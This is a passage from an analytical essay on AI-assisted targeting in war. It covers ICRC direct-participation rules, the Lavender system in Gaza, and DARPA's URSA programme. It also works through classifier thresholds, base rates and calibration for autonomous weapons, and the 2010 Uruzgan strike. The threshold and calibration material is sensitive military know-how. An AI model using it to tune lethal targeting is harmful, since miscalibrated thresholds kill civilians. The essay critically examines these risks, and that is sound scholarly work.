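Under the ICRC's test, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only through an act that meets all of these conditions:

1. Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
2. Direct causation: the act is likely to cause that harm directly, either by itself or as an integral part of a coordinated military operation.
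3. Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to cause that harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

Harm to military operations need not involve violence. Tapping enemy commanders' telephones and clearing enemy mines both reach the threshold. A civilian who refuses to act as a scout does not reach it, whatever his reasons.

The ICRC defines direct causation as causing harm in a single step, so making or paying for weapons does not count. Because military operations involve many people, the definition also covers anyone whose task is an integral part of a particular attack, such as marking the target for a drone. Distance in space or time does not matter. The drone's pilot participates directly from hundreds of kilometres away, but a woman who brings soup to the trench does not, even though she is close to the fighters.

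The ICRC judges belligerent nexus by the objective purpose of the act, not the person's motive. A civilian who plants a bomb under duress can therefore lose protection from direct attack, and so can a child. An exception covers people who do not know they are taking part in hostilities, such as a driver unaware of the bomb in his van. The experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers cannot reliably determine private motives during an operation and should not have to base split-second decisions on them.

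Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, calls the guidance controversial. He thinks an observer can establish harm and causation objectively, but that the nexus is hard to identify because it depends so much on the person's perceived intent. He seems too optimistic about causation, which often depends on where a truck is going or what someone is saying into a phone.

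### When protection returns

Lawyers also disagree about how soon a civilian who has taken part in hostilities regains protection from attack. For the ICRC, the loss of protection lasts only as long as the specific act, including preparation and travel to and from it. Critics call this a "revolving door" because someone who plants bombs every night would be protected during the day. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* rejects revolving-door protection. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the manual's approach with the ICRC's. The ICRC acknowledges that Israel's High Court of Justice has used an argument similar to the critics'.

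The ICRC replies mainly that when a civilian is doing nothing hostile, nobody can reliably establish that he has fought repeatedly and means to do so again, and that attacks based on such guesses would inevitably kill the wrong people. Its idea of membership also narrows the complaint, because a man who plants bombs every night for an armed group probably has a continuous combat function and is a lawful target by day as well. The complaint still applies to people who fight repeatedly but have no lasting place in any group.

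Which view an army takes affects what it needs from AI. If civilians regain protection after each hostile act, the army mostly needs to recognise acts while they are happening. If they do not, the army has a reason to record who did what, find those people again weeks later and attack them at home. The software must then identify individuals reliably, because an error can lead the army to kill someone who has never done anything hostile.

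### Five hard cases

A thermal camera trained on a man digging beside a road at night records a warm figure bending over, a long tool and perhaps an object going into the ground. It does not show what the object is. The man is taking a direct part in hostilities if he is burying a bomb, but not if he is laying a drainpipe. He might instead be removing a mine, which counts as direct participation if he is clearing the way for fighters, but not if he is a farmer who wants to plough, because he is then not acting for either side. Timing also matters, because the ICRC treats planting a bomb as direct participation but assembling one in a workshop as indirect, although its experts were divided over whether bomb-making could sometimes count as direct.

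Even a perfect image of a woman on a roof with a phone would not show what she is saying. The ICRC writes that acting as a lookout in an ambush is certainly direct participation, even if there are several other lookouts. Its experts discussed a woman who repeatedly peeked into a building to show attackers where troops were sheltering. They thought her status depended on how important the information was to a particular attack. A woman who phones her sister to warn her about the same troops is not participating. Intercepting the call may not reveal its purpose, because the whole message could be "they're by the bakery" in either case.

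Suppose next that a farmer who keeps a rifle against looters raises it and fires. Whether he is taking a direct part in hostilities depends on whom he is shooting at and why. If they are thieves, he is responding to a crime that is not part of the war. If they are enemy soldiers, he normally is taking a direct part. But the ICRC makes an exception for civilians who defend themselves against unlawful violence, such as an attempt by soldiers to murder the family. Footage that begins with the farmer's first shot will not show what the soldiers came to do.

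Whether a civilian carrying supplies is directly participating in hostilities depends on the cargo and the destination. According to the ICRC, a civilian who drives ammunition to an active firing position at the front is almost certainly participating, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. The truck in the second case is still a military objective, but an attacker has to count the driver's probable death as civilian harm when judging whether the attack is proportionate. Delivering food is different because it harms the enemy only indirectly, even in the middle of a battle. Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* lists carrying supplies to combat units among the acts that can amount to direct participation, without distinguishing food from ammunition. Boxes of food and boxes of ammunition in the back of a van look the same from the air.

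The war in Ukraine has made vans even harder to interpret, because one near the front may contain an assault team, a wounded man or a family trying to leave. Wood notes that both armies, short of equipment, have used civilian vehicles to move supplies, evacuate the wounded and carry out rapid assaults. An army that regularly uses civilian vehicles this way is obliged to mark them, but Wood accepts that their use makes identification harder for both people and machines.

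The last case is the ICRC's example of a thief who steals weapons from a base. The theft looks the same on camera and does the same harm whether he means to sell the weapons for his own profit or to help the enemy, so only the belligerent nexus distinguishes the two. Being paid does not rule out that nexus, since a man whom an armed group pays to bury a bomb is still taking part in hostilities. A drone could follow the crates to whoever receives them, but the guards would have to decide whether to shoot before then. A thief who knowingly sells to the enemy is harder to classify, because he wants the money but the sale also arms one side.

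### Recognising acts and inferring membership

Armies can apply AI to these questions in two ways. One is to recognise visible acts, using the activity models described earlier. This works best when the act is nearly conclusive, as when people drop shells into a mortar. When someone is digging or phoning, even a model that recognised the act perfectly would supply only part of the answer.

The other approach is to infer who belongs to an armed group from patterns of movement, contacts and communications collected over weeks or months. A model that does this can flag a man while he is asleep, because it doesn't need to detect a hostile act. Vestner compares this to signature strikes, in which attackers target people whose activities fit a profile without knowing who they are. He expects that states using AI will also deduce direct participation in hostilities from observable behaviour, and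 will replace the judgement of a reasonable commander with preset levels of probability. He is predicting what states will do, and their doing it would not make a poor profile lawful.

The ICRC's guidance allows some inference from patterns. Armies may identify a member of an armed group from "conclusive behaviour", such as repeatedly taking a direct part in hostilities in circumstances that point to a continuing role. But the ICRC argues that membership cannot rest on "abstract affiliation, family ties, or other criteria prone to error, arbitrariness or abuse". If a model placed the same man at five mortar attacks, that would therefore be relevant evidence of membership, whereas frequent phone calls to a cousin who is a commander would add very little.

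Software might do the first job better than people, because it can search months of footage that no analyst has time to watch. But it would have to recognise the same man on five nights, and the trackers described earlier can lose someone who walks behind a shed. Phone records are much easier to link, so armies are tempted to rely on a person's contacts.

### Lavender

The best-documented system of this kind is Lavender, which Israel's army has used in Gaza. Most of what is known about it comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham, whose investigation *Lavender* ran in +972 Magazine in April 2024. It begins with a 2021 book that the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, wrote under a pseudonym. The commander proposed a machine that would process huge amounts of data and generate thousands of potential targets, arguing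 that people were too slow to find and approve targets themselves.

According to International Business Times' *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, which draws on the investigation, Lavender learned the features of known militants and then searched for them in the general population. Fortune (2024) reports that it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The features reportedly included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing one's phone or address. Frequent moves may once have helped to identify people in hiding. After October 2023 the war drove most of Gaza's population from home, often several times, and this distribution shift would have made the same feature common among ordinary families.

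The officers put Lavender's accuracy at 90 per cent, a figure that reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names the system had flagged. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no apparent link to an armed group. Abraham's sources said the system mistakenly flagged some people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, some who were using a phone that had once belonged to one, and some police officers and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants.

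Even if the 10 per cent figure is right, the law probably protected a larger share of the people on the list. The check appears to have counted a name as correct if the person had a link to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Under the ICRC's guidance, a link alone does not make someone a fighter, and a financier or a militant's driver may well be a civilian. The figure also does not show how many fighters Lavender missed, because the checkers looked only at people it had flagged.

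Human review seems to have been brief. According to a passage reprinted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists early in the war and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said they spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Fortune could not verify the sources' accounts.

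Israel's army disputes this account. It told reporters that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* reports the army's position that the system only helps to manage intelligence and finds correlations in the data. The two accounts differ less over the software than over what the analysts did, so a description of the software cannot resolve the dispute. A ranked list of correlations is an intelligence tool if analysts investigate every name, but it largely decides who becomes a target if they spend 20 seconds on each.

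Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) is more favourable, suggesting that Lavender could be a useful start if the army employed enough analysts to investigate each of the 37,000 people. This is fair, but at two hours a name, the investigations would take 74,000 hours, or more than four months for 100 analysts working 40 hours a week. Much of the information about where people lived and whom they called would be out of date before the analysts finished.

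Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (September 2024) concluded that four digital tools Israel's army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An article from the Lieber Institute describes reports that Unit 8200 also ran a facial recognition programme, which picked out faces from crowds and grainy drone footage. The article warns that Lavender could produce false positives if it takes input from such a programme. A wrong match would add one man's movements to another man's file, and the resulting pattern could look convincing. No outside body appears to have measured Lavender's error rate.

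### Labels that nobody can check

Anyone can check the pictures used to train a model to recognise rifles, but a model that recognises members of an armed group needs examples of members and non-members, and both are hard to obtain. Captured membership lists and confessions can identify some fighters. Otherwise the labels come from intelligence files, which contain earlier analysts' opinions. Lavender's training data reportedly included civil defence workers because the developers used a loose definition of a Hamas operative, and a model trained this way will flag more civil defence workers.

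Reliable examples of civilians are even scarcer. An army has little reason to investigate a baker thoroughly enough to establish that he is not a fighter, so the available data consist of some people with the label "fighter" and a great many with no label at all. A model trained to separate these two groups learns to recognise people who resemble those already in the files. If *x* stands for a person's recorded features, its score estimates

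P(labelled | *x*) = *c*(*x*) × P(fighter | *x*),

where *c*(*x*) is the chance that the army has already identified a fighter with those features. If *c* were the same for everyone, the army could divide by it and recover the probability it wants. But intelligence services find people who use phones much more easily than people who avoid them.

Suppose *c* is 0.5 for heavy phone users and 0.1 for people who rarely use a phone. A man who rarely uses a phone and has a 40 per cent chance of being a fighter scores 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04. A heavy phone user with only a 10 per cent chance scores 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, and ranks above him. The ranking therefore partly reflects how easy people are to watch. Collecting more phone records would not correct this, because *c* would still differ between the two men.

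Wrong labels can also spread through contacts. For example, software might flag anyone in regular contact with at least three known militants. If intelligence files wrongly list three of the twelve staff at an ambulance station as militants, and all the staff regularly phone one another, the software will flag the other nine. If the army adds those nine to its list of known militants, everyone at the station will have eleven listed contacts. The software will then also flag a hospital porter who regularly calls three of the nine, although he has never spoken to any of the original three.

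An analyst who then reviews one of the ambulance drivers will find links to eleven militants and may treat them as eleven separate pieces of evidence, although they all come from the same three mistakes. It is not publicly known whether Lavender used its own output in this way, but any system that counts contacts with suspects is vulnerable to this problem. A strike seldom corrects the record, because the dead man cannot contest his label. If the army records him as a militant, his record becomes another false example.

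### Waiting for an armed hostile act

Where fighters and civilians look alike, Wood proposes that a machine treat everyone as a civilian until there is conclusive evidence that a person is taking a direct part in hostilities. A machine that relies on object recognition alone would check whether the person is armed and whether he is using the weapon in a way that makes him a lawful target, for example by pointing it at friendly troops or at people whom the law protects.

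He does not claim that this covers the whole law. In his footnotes he accepts that direct participation is much broader, and that an army may attack members of an armed group at any time if it knows who they are. He also points out that human soldiers usually cannot distinguish fighters in civilian clothes from residents when nobody is fighting, and often have to hold their fire as well. The rule gives these results in the cases above and a few others:

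| Person | Legal position | Result under Wood's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Man firing at soldiers in support of an armed group | Lawful target | Correctly attacked |
| Farmer carrying a rifle to his field | Protected | Correctly spared |
| Ambulance driver with suspicious contacts | Protected | Correctly spared |
| Man burying a bomb | Lawful target | Miss |
| Lookout directing mortar fire by phone | Lawful target | Miss |
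| Armed group's sniper asleep at home | Lawful target | Miss |
| Farmer aiming at looters | Protected | False alarm |
| Cleaner holding a mop like a rifle | Protected | False alarm if the software mistakes the mop for a rifle |

The rule would prevent many false alarms because it spares everyone who digs, phones or drives for innocent reasons. It also does not depend on unreliable membership labels, as Lavender did. But it spares people who fight without a visible weapon too. An enemy who learned the rule would use more lookouts and buried bombs, which would put soldiers driving along the road in more danger. An army could give cases without a visible weapon to human analysts, who might intercept a call or send a patrol to check where someone has dug.

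Wood expects that a machine that positively identifies an armed hostile act will rarely target someone the law protects. That is plausible in a firefight between an army and a guerrilla band, but less so in the failed states and civil conflicts he describes, where civilians may have to carry weapons and may look just like fighters. Even software that works correctly would identify the farmer who aims at looters as hostile, because the looters are civilians and the law protects them from attack. But he is defending his property, not helping a party to the conflict, and answering Wood's two questions would not show that.

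Aiming a rifle is also harder to detect than carrying one. When someone 200 metres away aims straight at the zoom lens described earlier, the rifle appears end-on, perhaps 3 pixels wide instead of 50 pixels long, so the robot must rely mostly on posture. A person using binoculars or a camera with a long lens holds both hands in front of the face in much the same way. A second robot some distance to one side would see the barrel much better if nothing blocked its view.

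Wood admits that machines mistake tools for weapons. In one of his examples, an army wants to destroy an enemy headquarters in a city, where five to ten civilians work alongside the soldiers. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small autonomous drone would recognise the soldiers by their combat dress, but would probably also kill three to five civilians, because it confuses mops and brooms with rifles and telephone receivers with pistols. Wood argues that if the attack is lawful, the army must choose the drone, because it kills fewer civilians.

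If those are the only choices, this is a strong argument. But the drone in the example does not follow the conservative rule, because it fires on people just for holding something that looks like a weapon. If it also required them to aim, most of the cleaners would probably survive, and it could still identify the soldiers by their clothes. The argument also compares the drone only with a bomb. A squad of soldiers could shout to the cleaner to drop the mop, so a drone compared with them would have to meet a much higher standard.

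## Acting on an uncertain classification

If a drone mistakes a mop for a rifle, the mistake does no harm until a person or system acts on it. Designers and commanders therefore have to decide how high a classification score must be to trigger each response. In a simple scheme, the software ignores anyone who scores below 0.3, keeps the camera on anyone between 0.3 and 0.7, and alerts an operator to anyone above 0.7. An autonomous weapon system would have one more band, perhaps above 0.95, in which it fires.

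An operator may see a classification without seeing how confident the system is in it. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a reconnaissance vehicle in a city where a river separates friendly territory from a demilitarised zone. At one point, an AI assistant advises the operator that no valid target is present. "Valid target" is a legal conclusion, and the operator cannot tell from that wording whether the software was 60 or 99 per cent sure.

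### How much doubt the law allows

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, anyone whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) makes a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilians before attacking.

Read literally, the presumption would forbid nearly every attack, because soldiers in combat almost always have some doubt. The lawyer Michael Schmitt, in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), argues that the drafters never meant it that way. Standards differ on how much doubt should prevent an attack, and none of those described here gives a percentage. The British manual refers to "substantial doubt". American troops in Iraq carried a card that required "reasonable certainty", while US counterterrorism strikes required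 "near certainty". In its 2003 Galić judgment, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker with the same information could reasonably believe that the target was a combatant.

The United States is not a party to the Protocol, and the 2015 edition of its *Law of War Manual* said customary law contained no such presumption. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) explains that the new text sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof" but rules out "mere speculation". Knowing only that someone is a man of military age is not enough to overcome the presumption.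 The check on Lavender's targets reportedly took 20 seconds and mainly established that the target was a man, so under this rule it would have added almost nothing.

An American commander may still attack despite some doubt, provided that he decides in good faith, takes feasible steps to verify the target and tries to limit incidental harm. What counts as reasonable depends on the time available, the risk to civilians and to his own troops, and the expected military advantage. Critics have also challenged the change from a military perspective. Another article in the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series criticises the Manual for not specifying how much information overcomes the presumption. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, in the same series, object to calling the duty a presumption.

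The Pentagon does not appear to have revised this passage since, but it has cut the staff who help commanders follow it. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams that worked to limit civilian harm. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, adds that the department developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that the cuts could be partly reversed. Because the standard relies on good faith and feasible checks, it offers less protection when fewer staff are available to carry out those checks.

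The Manual's approach is also poorly suited to software. A weapon that fires at scores above 0.95 applies a fixed standard of proof, whatever the Manual provides. Its commander can choose a different threshold for each mission, but the threshold stays the same after activation, even if circumstances change.

### Base rates at a crossing

Suppose that 1,000 people pass through a crossing and 20 of them are fighters. A system flags 95 per cent of the fighters and 5 per cent of the civilians, which sounds accurate. It flags 19 fighters and 49 civilians, so the probability that a flagged person is a fighter is

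19 / (19 + 49) = 28 per cent.

Most of the people the system flags at the crossing are civilians because civilians far outnumber fighters there. The share of fighters in the crowd, 2 per cent, is the base rate. If the same system watched a trench where 900 of 1,000 people were fighters, it would flag 855 fighters and 5 civilians, so more than 99 per cent of those flagged would be fighters. An army that tested the system at the trench would learn very little about how far to trust a flag at the crossing.

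The base rate is usually a guess, too. With 10 fighters in the crowd instead of 20, the 28 per cent falls to 16 per cent, and with 40 it rises to 44 per cent. To reach 95 per cent at the original crossing while still finding 19 fighters, the system could flag only one of the 980 civilians, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

A second check can greatly improve a classification, but only if its errors have different causes from those of the first. Suppose another camera with the same error rates checks the 68 flagged people from the other side of the road. If its errors are independent of the first camera's, it will flag about 18 fighters and 2 or 3 civilians, and the probability that a person flagged by both cameras is a fighter rises to 88 per cent. That probability stays at 28 per cent if both cameras mistake the same crutches for rifles, because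 they will flag the same 49 civilians.

### Where to set the threshold

The threshold for attacking comes from the same comparison of expected costs as the one for honouring surrender signals. Let *p* be the probability that someone is a fighter, *C* the cost of attacking a civilian and *F* the cost of sparing a fighter. Attacking has the lower expected cost only if (1 − *p*)*C* < *pF*, or

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *F*).

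If attacking a civilian is 19 times as bad as sparing a fighter, an attack is justified only when the probability that the person is a fighter exceeds 19/20, or 95 per cent. The 68 people flagged at the crossing included 49 civilians and 19 fighters, so attacking them all would do 49 × 19, or 931, units of harm, against 19 units for sparing them all. An army could justify acting on a flag that is right 28 per cent of the time only if it counted killing a civilian as less than two-fifths as bad as sparing a fighter.

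The formula uses the probability that someone is a fighter, but a fighter who has fainted is not a lawful target. It also leaves out harm to bystanders, such as a child standing next to the target, which the attacker must consider under the rule against excessive incidental harm. It allows only two actions, although a patrol could also wait or ask a question. No treaty specifies the number 19. The formula also treats each attack separately. If an army carried out 1,000 strikes, each with exactly a 95 per cent probability that the target was a fighter, it should expect to hit 50 civilians, and a commander who found every strike reasonable might not accept that total.

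Schmitt rejects a single threshold for all attacks. He argues that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, which means a larger *F* in the formula. If the suspect may be driving a truck bomb towards a barracks and *F* is ten times larger, the threshold falls from 95 to 66 per cent. Schmitt would also discount the target's value by the chance that destroying it will not have the desired effect. If that chance is a half, *F* halves and the threshold rises to 79 per cent.

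This is closer to how commanders reason, but it gives a civilian whom the software mistakes for a general less protection than one it mistakes for a private. The same faulty intelligence may be the source of both the mistaken identity and the target's supposed importance.

The ICRC objects to putting these judgements into numbers at all. It describes decisions about a person's status as contextual and qualitative, and holds that they "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae" that designers could write into a target profile. It accepts that attackers have to weigh risks, and tells them in its guidance on direct participation, which Schmitt quotes, to consider the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would do. But it objects to settling the result before anyone knows who will come into view.

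A soldier who fires also accepts some risk of error, and a written threshold at least gives lawyers a number they can inspect and dispute. These points support using a threshold to set how much risk to accept, but a threshold doesn't improve the evidence used to estimate *p*. For the thief at the military base, *p* depends on what he means to do with the weapons. The camera records nothing about that, and changing the threshold can't make up for the missing evidence.

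### When a score of 0.95 does not mean 95 per cent

The formula works only if *p* is a real probability, and a model's score often isn't. Calibration is how closely a model's scores match how often it is right. Testers check it by collecting all the cases that scored around 0.8 and counting how many the model classified correctly. If about 80 per cent were correct, the model is well calibrated at that level for the people in the test.

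A calibrated score can mislead when the model is used on a crowd with a different mix of fighters and civilians. Suppose developers calibrated a model on equal numbers of each, so that a score of 0.95 meant odds of 19 to 1 that the person was a fighter. At the crossing, where 20 people in 1,000 are fighters, the starting odds are 1 to 49. Multiplying the two gives odds of 19 to 49, or a 28 per cent chance that the person is a fighter. A person there would have to score about 0.999 to justify 95 per cent confidence. The correction is simple, but the army needs to know the base rate to make it.

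A model can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for a small group. Suppose it gives 1,000 people a score of 0.9 and is right about 900 of them, as it should be. If 50 of the 1,000 use crutches, the model could be right about only 10 of those 50, or 20 per cent, and still reach 900 by being right about 94 per cent of everyone else.

Developers often correct an overconfident model by dividing all its raw scores by a constant, called a temperature, before converting them into shares. They choose the constant that makes the model's confidence fit a set of test cases. With a temperature of 2, the wounded man whose flailing arm the earlier model labelled "throwing, 0.70" gets 0.48 instead. The soldier who really was throwing a grenade also drops to 0.48, because the gaps between his raw scores were the same. The correction lowers the model's confidence for everyone, so it cannot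 single out the unfamiliar movement. To do that, testers would need examples of similar movements with known answers, which they lack because the movement is unfamiliar.

### How quickly a classification goes out of date

Even a perfectly calibrated score applies only to the moment the image was taken. If people's status changes at a steady rate of 2 per cent a minute, and nobody changes back, the probability that a correct classification still holds after *t* minutes is e^(−0.02*t*), which is about 82 per cent after ten minutes and 50 per cent after 35.

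At this rate, if the army was certain that a man was a lawful target, its confidence would fall below a 95 per cent threshold after about two and a half minutes, or after one minute if it had started at 97 per cent. The rate of 2 per cent a minute is invented, and real rates vary enormously. A soldier asleep in barracks will probably still be a lawful target in an hour, while one under mortar fire may become protected in the next second.

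The Manual's 2023 list of feasible precautions includes reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals and whenever new information arrives, and confirming during the attack that the target is the intended one. An autonomous weapon system could do part of this very well, since it can take a new picture a fraction of a second before it fires. But the picture updates only the visible evidence. If the commander activated the weapon because a scout had reported that only soldiers were in the trench, that report could be out of date by the time the weapon fires, and a new picture of a man with a rifle would not show whether a family has since taken shelter behind him.

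### Holding fire when no soldier is at risk

The roboticist Ronald Arkin offers the best-known argument that machines could handle uncertainty better than soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself when it can't identify the person in front of it. A commander can sacrifice it if necessary, so it doesn't have to fire before the person is identified. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may feel that he has to.

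Replacing a soldier with a robot lowers *F*, the harm from sparing a fighter, and so raises the threshold. Suppose that four-fifths of that harm comes from the danger to the soldier who hesitates, and the rest from what the fighter may do later. If losing the robot counts as no harm, *F* falls from 1 to 0.2 and the threshold rises from 95 to 99 per cent. The robot can also let the other side fire first, which is much better evidence than posture that someone is a fighter.

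The argument is sound, but it supports taking soldiers out of danger more than taking the decision away from humans. An operator steering a robot from a command centre isn't in danger either, and can wait just as long. Autonomy helps only when the radio link fails or the operator has too many machines to watch. Many robots will also be near people they are supposed to protect, where hesitation again puts lives at risk, so a robot escorting a squad has roughly the same *F* as the squad.

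Robots can wait for better evidence before firing only if the army lets them. They are expensive and the enemy will shoot at those that hesitate, so a commander who keeps losing them may lower the level of certainty required to fire. Waiting is also useful only if better evidence is likely to arrive. Ten more minutes of video may show that a man with a spade is laying a drainpipe, but it probably won't show why a woman is on the phone.

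### Testing people's reactions

If no evidence is coming, troops can try to elicit some. DARPA studied this in its Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) programme. According to DARPA, the aim was to find hostile forces in cities before American troops came into contact with them, using sensors, algorithms and measurable human responses. Humans would make the final decision on whether to escalate. GCN (2018) reported that the system would observe how people responded both to natural events and to stimuli it had created, to help deduce their intent.

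In FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019), Philip Root of DARPA explained the idea with the example of a van approaching a checkpoint at 55 miles per hour. It is about 370 metres away, so the soldiers have 15 seconds to decide whether it contains explosives or children, and it would look the same from outside either way. They put out a stop sign, then perhaps send up a flare or fire warning shots, and learn something from the driver's response each time. URSA would test people on foot in a similar way. A drone might announce that American forces were coming and recommend going indoors, shine a laser on the ground to check that someone had noticed, or play a popping sound to which fighters and civilians might respond differently.

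The value of such a test depends on how differently fighters and civilians respond. If 90 per cent of fighters and 30 per cent of civilians ignore an announcement, the odds that someone is a fighter triple when that person ignores it. For a person flagged at the crossing, the odds rise from 19:49 to 57:49, which raises the probability from 28 to 54 per cent.

Root expected to repeat the tests, and said that a driver who ignored several signs would at some point have "failed a number of tests". Four announcements ignored by a flagged man would raise the probability to 97 per cent, past the 95 per cent threshold, but only if each counted as separate evidence. A deaf man ignores all four for the same reason, so the last three add nothing. Root was aware of this, and suggested the laser for people who might be deaf or unable to hear over street noise. Combining sounds and lights is a much better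 design than using a louder loudspeaker, although a man who has gone out to find his daughter may still understand the message and not comply.

Root said in the interview that anyone left outside after a warning "would then have hostile intent". Shortly afterwards he said, correctly, that people might have a really good reason to stay outside and that staying did not make them hostile. The mistake matters because a programmer could easily write it into software as a rule, and fighters who know the rule could avoid being classed as hostile by going indoors.

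Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019) reports that DARPA consulted ethicists before signing any technical contracts, then awarded $22.6 million to four companies for the first phase. Root admitted that there was little data on how people respond to drones in this way and that he was not convinced the project would work. He still thought someone should try, because soldiers at checkpoints were already making these decisions with almost no information.

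The programme went on to a second phase. Kitware, one of the contractors, planned field tests from 2020 to spring 2022 with fixed cameras, drones and ground robots. DARPA does not seem to have published any results, including how well URSA separated fighters from civilians or how many civilians failed its tests. The lack of published results is weak evidence either way of whether URSA worked, since DARPA may have had reasons for secrecy besides failure.

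### Reactions to the machine itself

People confronted by a drone react to the drone itself, whether or not they are fighters. Someone who runs may be a fighter escaping or a shopkeeper who has seen drones attack, and someone who freezes may be hiding a weapon or may just be terrified. Root expected most people to get angry at a drone buzzing in their face, and perhaps to throw a rock at it. He added that in real interrogations the angry suspects are often innocent people furious at being caught up in the matter. If so, software that treated anger as hostility would classify many innocent people as hostile.

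Running could mislead in the same way. If fighters have trained themselves to stay calm under drones, perhaps 30 per cent of them run while 60 per cent of civilians do. Running then halves the odds that a flagged person is a fighter, and the probability at the crossing falls from 28 to 16 per cent. In another town, where nobody has seen an armed drone and only fighters have reason to flee, running would raise the probability instead. A model trained in one town would therefore make confident errors about people who run in the other.

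Reactions may even depend on the machine's appearance. *Human-Centric Aware UAV Trajectory Planning in Search and Rescue Missions* (2024) reports a survey about disaster-relief drones in which people said they would be less likely to run from designs that resembled animals or had feminine cues. This is slight evidence, because the participants were predicting their own behaviour in an imagined rescue. If the effect is real, an army that bought a new model of drone would have to measure people's reactions again.

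The Manual's list of precautions includes sending messages to elicit a revealing reaction. Its examples are mostly of ships ordered to stop, aircraft directed by an interceptor, and medical units given a warning. Captains and pilots have rules for answering such messages, so a refusal is informative. A villager addressed by a drone has no such rules and may not know which side sent it.

An army could establish the missing baseline for ordinary fear by flying the same drone over people it has no reason to suspect and recording what they do. But Root said that the programme should begin with some suspicion and "shouldn't terrorize people who are not suspicious".

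## How misread behaviour leads to civilian harm

A person who runs from a drone is in danger only if someone interprets the running as hostile and acts on that interpretation. In the best-documented cases, someone watching a screen labelled an ambiguous act, and others passed the label on to people who had not seen the act, usually without mentioning the original doubt. The watchers then looked for signs that fitted the label, and someone fired when time seemed to be running out.

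Nearly all the detailed evidence on how misread behaviour leads to civilian harm concerns people using cameras or their own eyes, and there is much less on operations supported by AI. Reporting on Lavender describes how the system produced names, but no public inquiry appears to have traced a name from the score it received to the people killed in a strike. The official findings on the three incidents below do not mention AI, although the full report on one of them, the Kabul strike, is classified.

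### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops were in the village of Khod, in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province. Some miles away, a Predator drone flown by a crew in Nevada was following three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians. The ground commander believed they were insurgents coming to reinforce others near him, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). A helicopter fired missiles and rockets at the vehicles, killing up to 23 people and wounding 12. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that the helicopter crew stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign of women and children.

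The commander could not see the vehicles, so he depended on the drone crew. Analysts in Florida were watching the same video and sent the crew typed messages. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs these exchanges from the investigation file. At 5:34 the pilot and the camera operator thought they saw a rifle and began calling the passengers "military-age males". Two minutes later the analysts reported at least one child, and then two. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to report children but not rifles, and told the ground team there were two "possible" children. When the analysts later reported an adolescent, the camera operator answered that "teenagers can fight".

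Once the crew had settled on a reading, they took almost everything they saw as support for it. They mistook cold patches on the passengers' chests in the infrared image for weapons hidden under clothing. They reported a scuffle in the back of a truck as possible use of human shields, and treated the dawn prayer, which devout Muslims everywhere perform, as a Taliban habit. Afghan soldiers on the ground said nobody drove there at night with headlights on, and their American partners read the headlights as a sign of attack, though an attacking force would have had good reason to switch them off.

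The message also became more alarming as it passed between units. The ground commander had asked for aircraft in case fighting broke out. The helicopter base logged the request as "troops in contact", the term for a firefight already under way. Soon after take-off, the officer leading the helicopters radioed that 35 to 50 Taliban were manoeuvring on the ground force's positions. A quarter of an hour earlier, the vehicles' passengers had been praying, about four miles from the nearest coalition troops.

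The drone crew tracked the vehicles for three and a half hours, so haste does not explain this strike very well. Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to check the first interpretation. The inquiry praised the ground commander for letting the situation develop, but concluded that "the time bought by that patience was wasted" because the crew reported inaccurately and two command posts failed to analyse what they received.

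Software that detected children would have repeated a warning the crew already had from the analysts. It might have changed the outcome if the crew had trusted a box labelled "child, 0.6" more than they trusted the analysts. A program would not have changed "children" to "possible children" out of irritation, and if it had sent its output directly to the ground commander, he would have received the warning unaltered.

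### A white Corolla in Kabul

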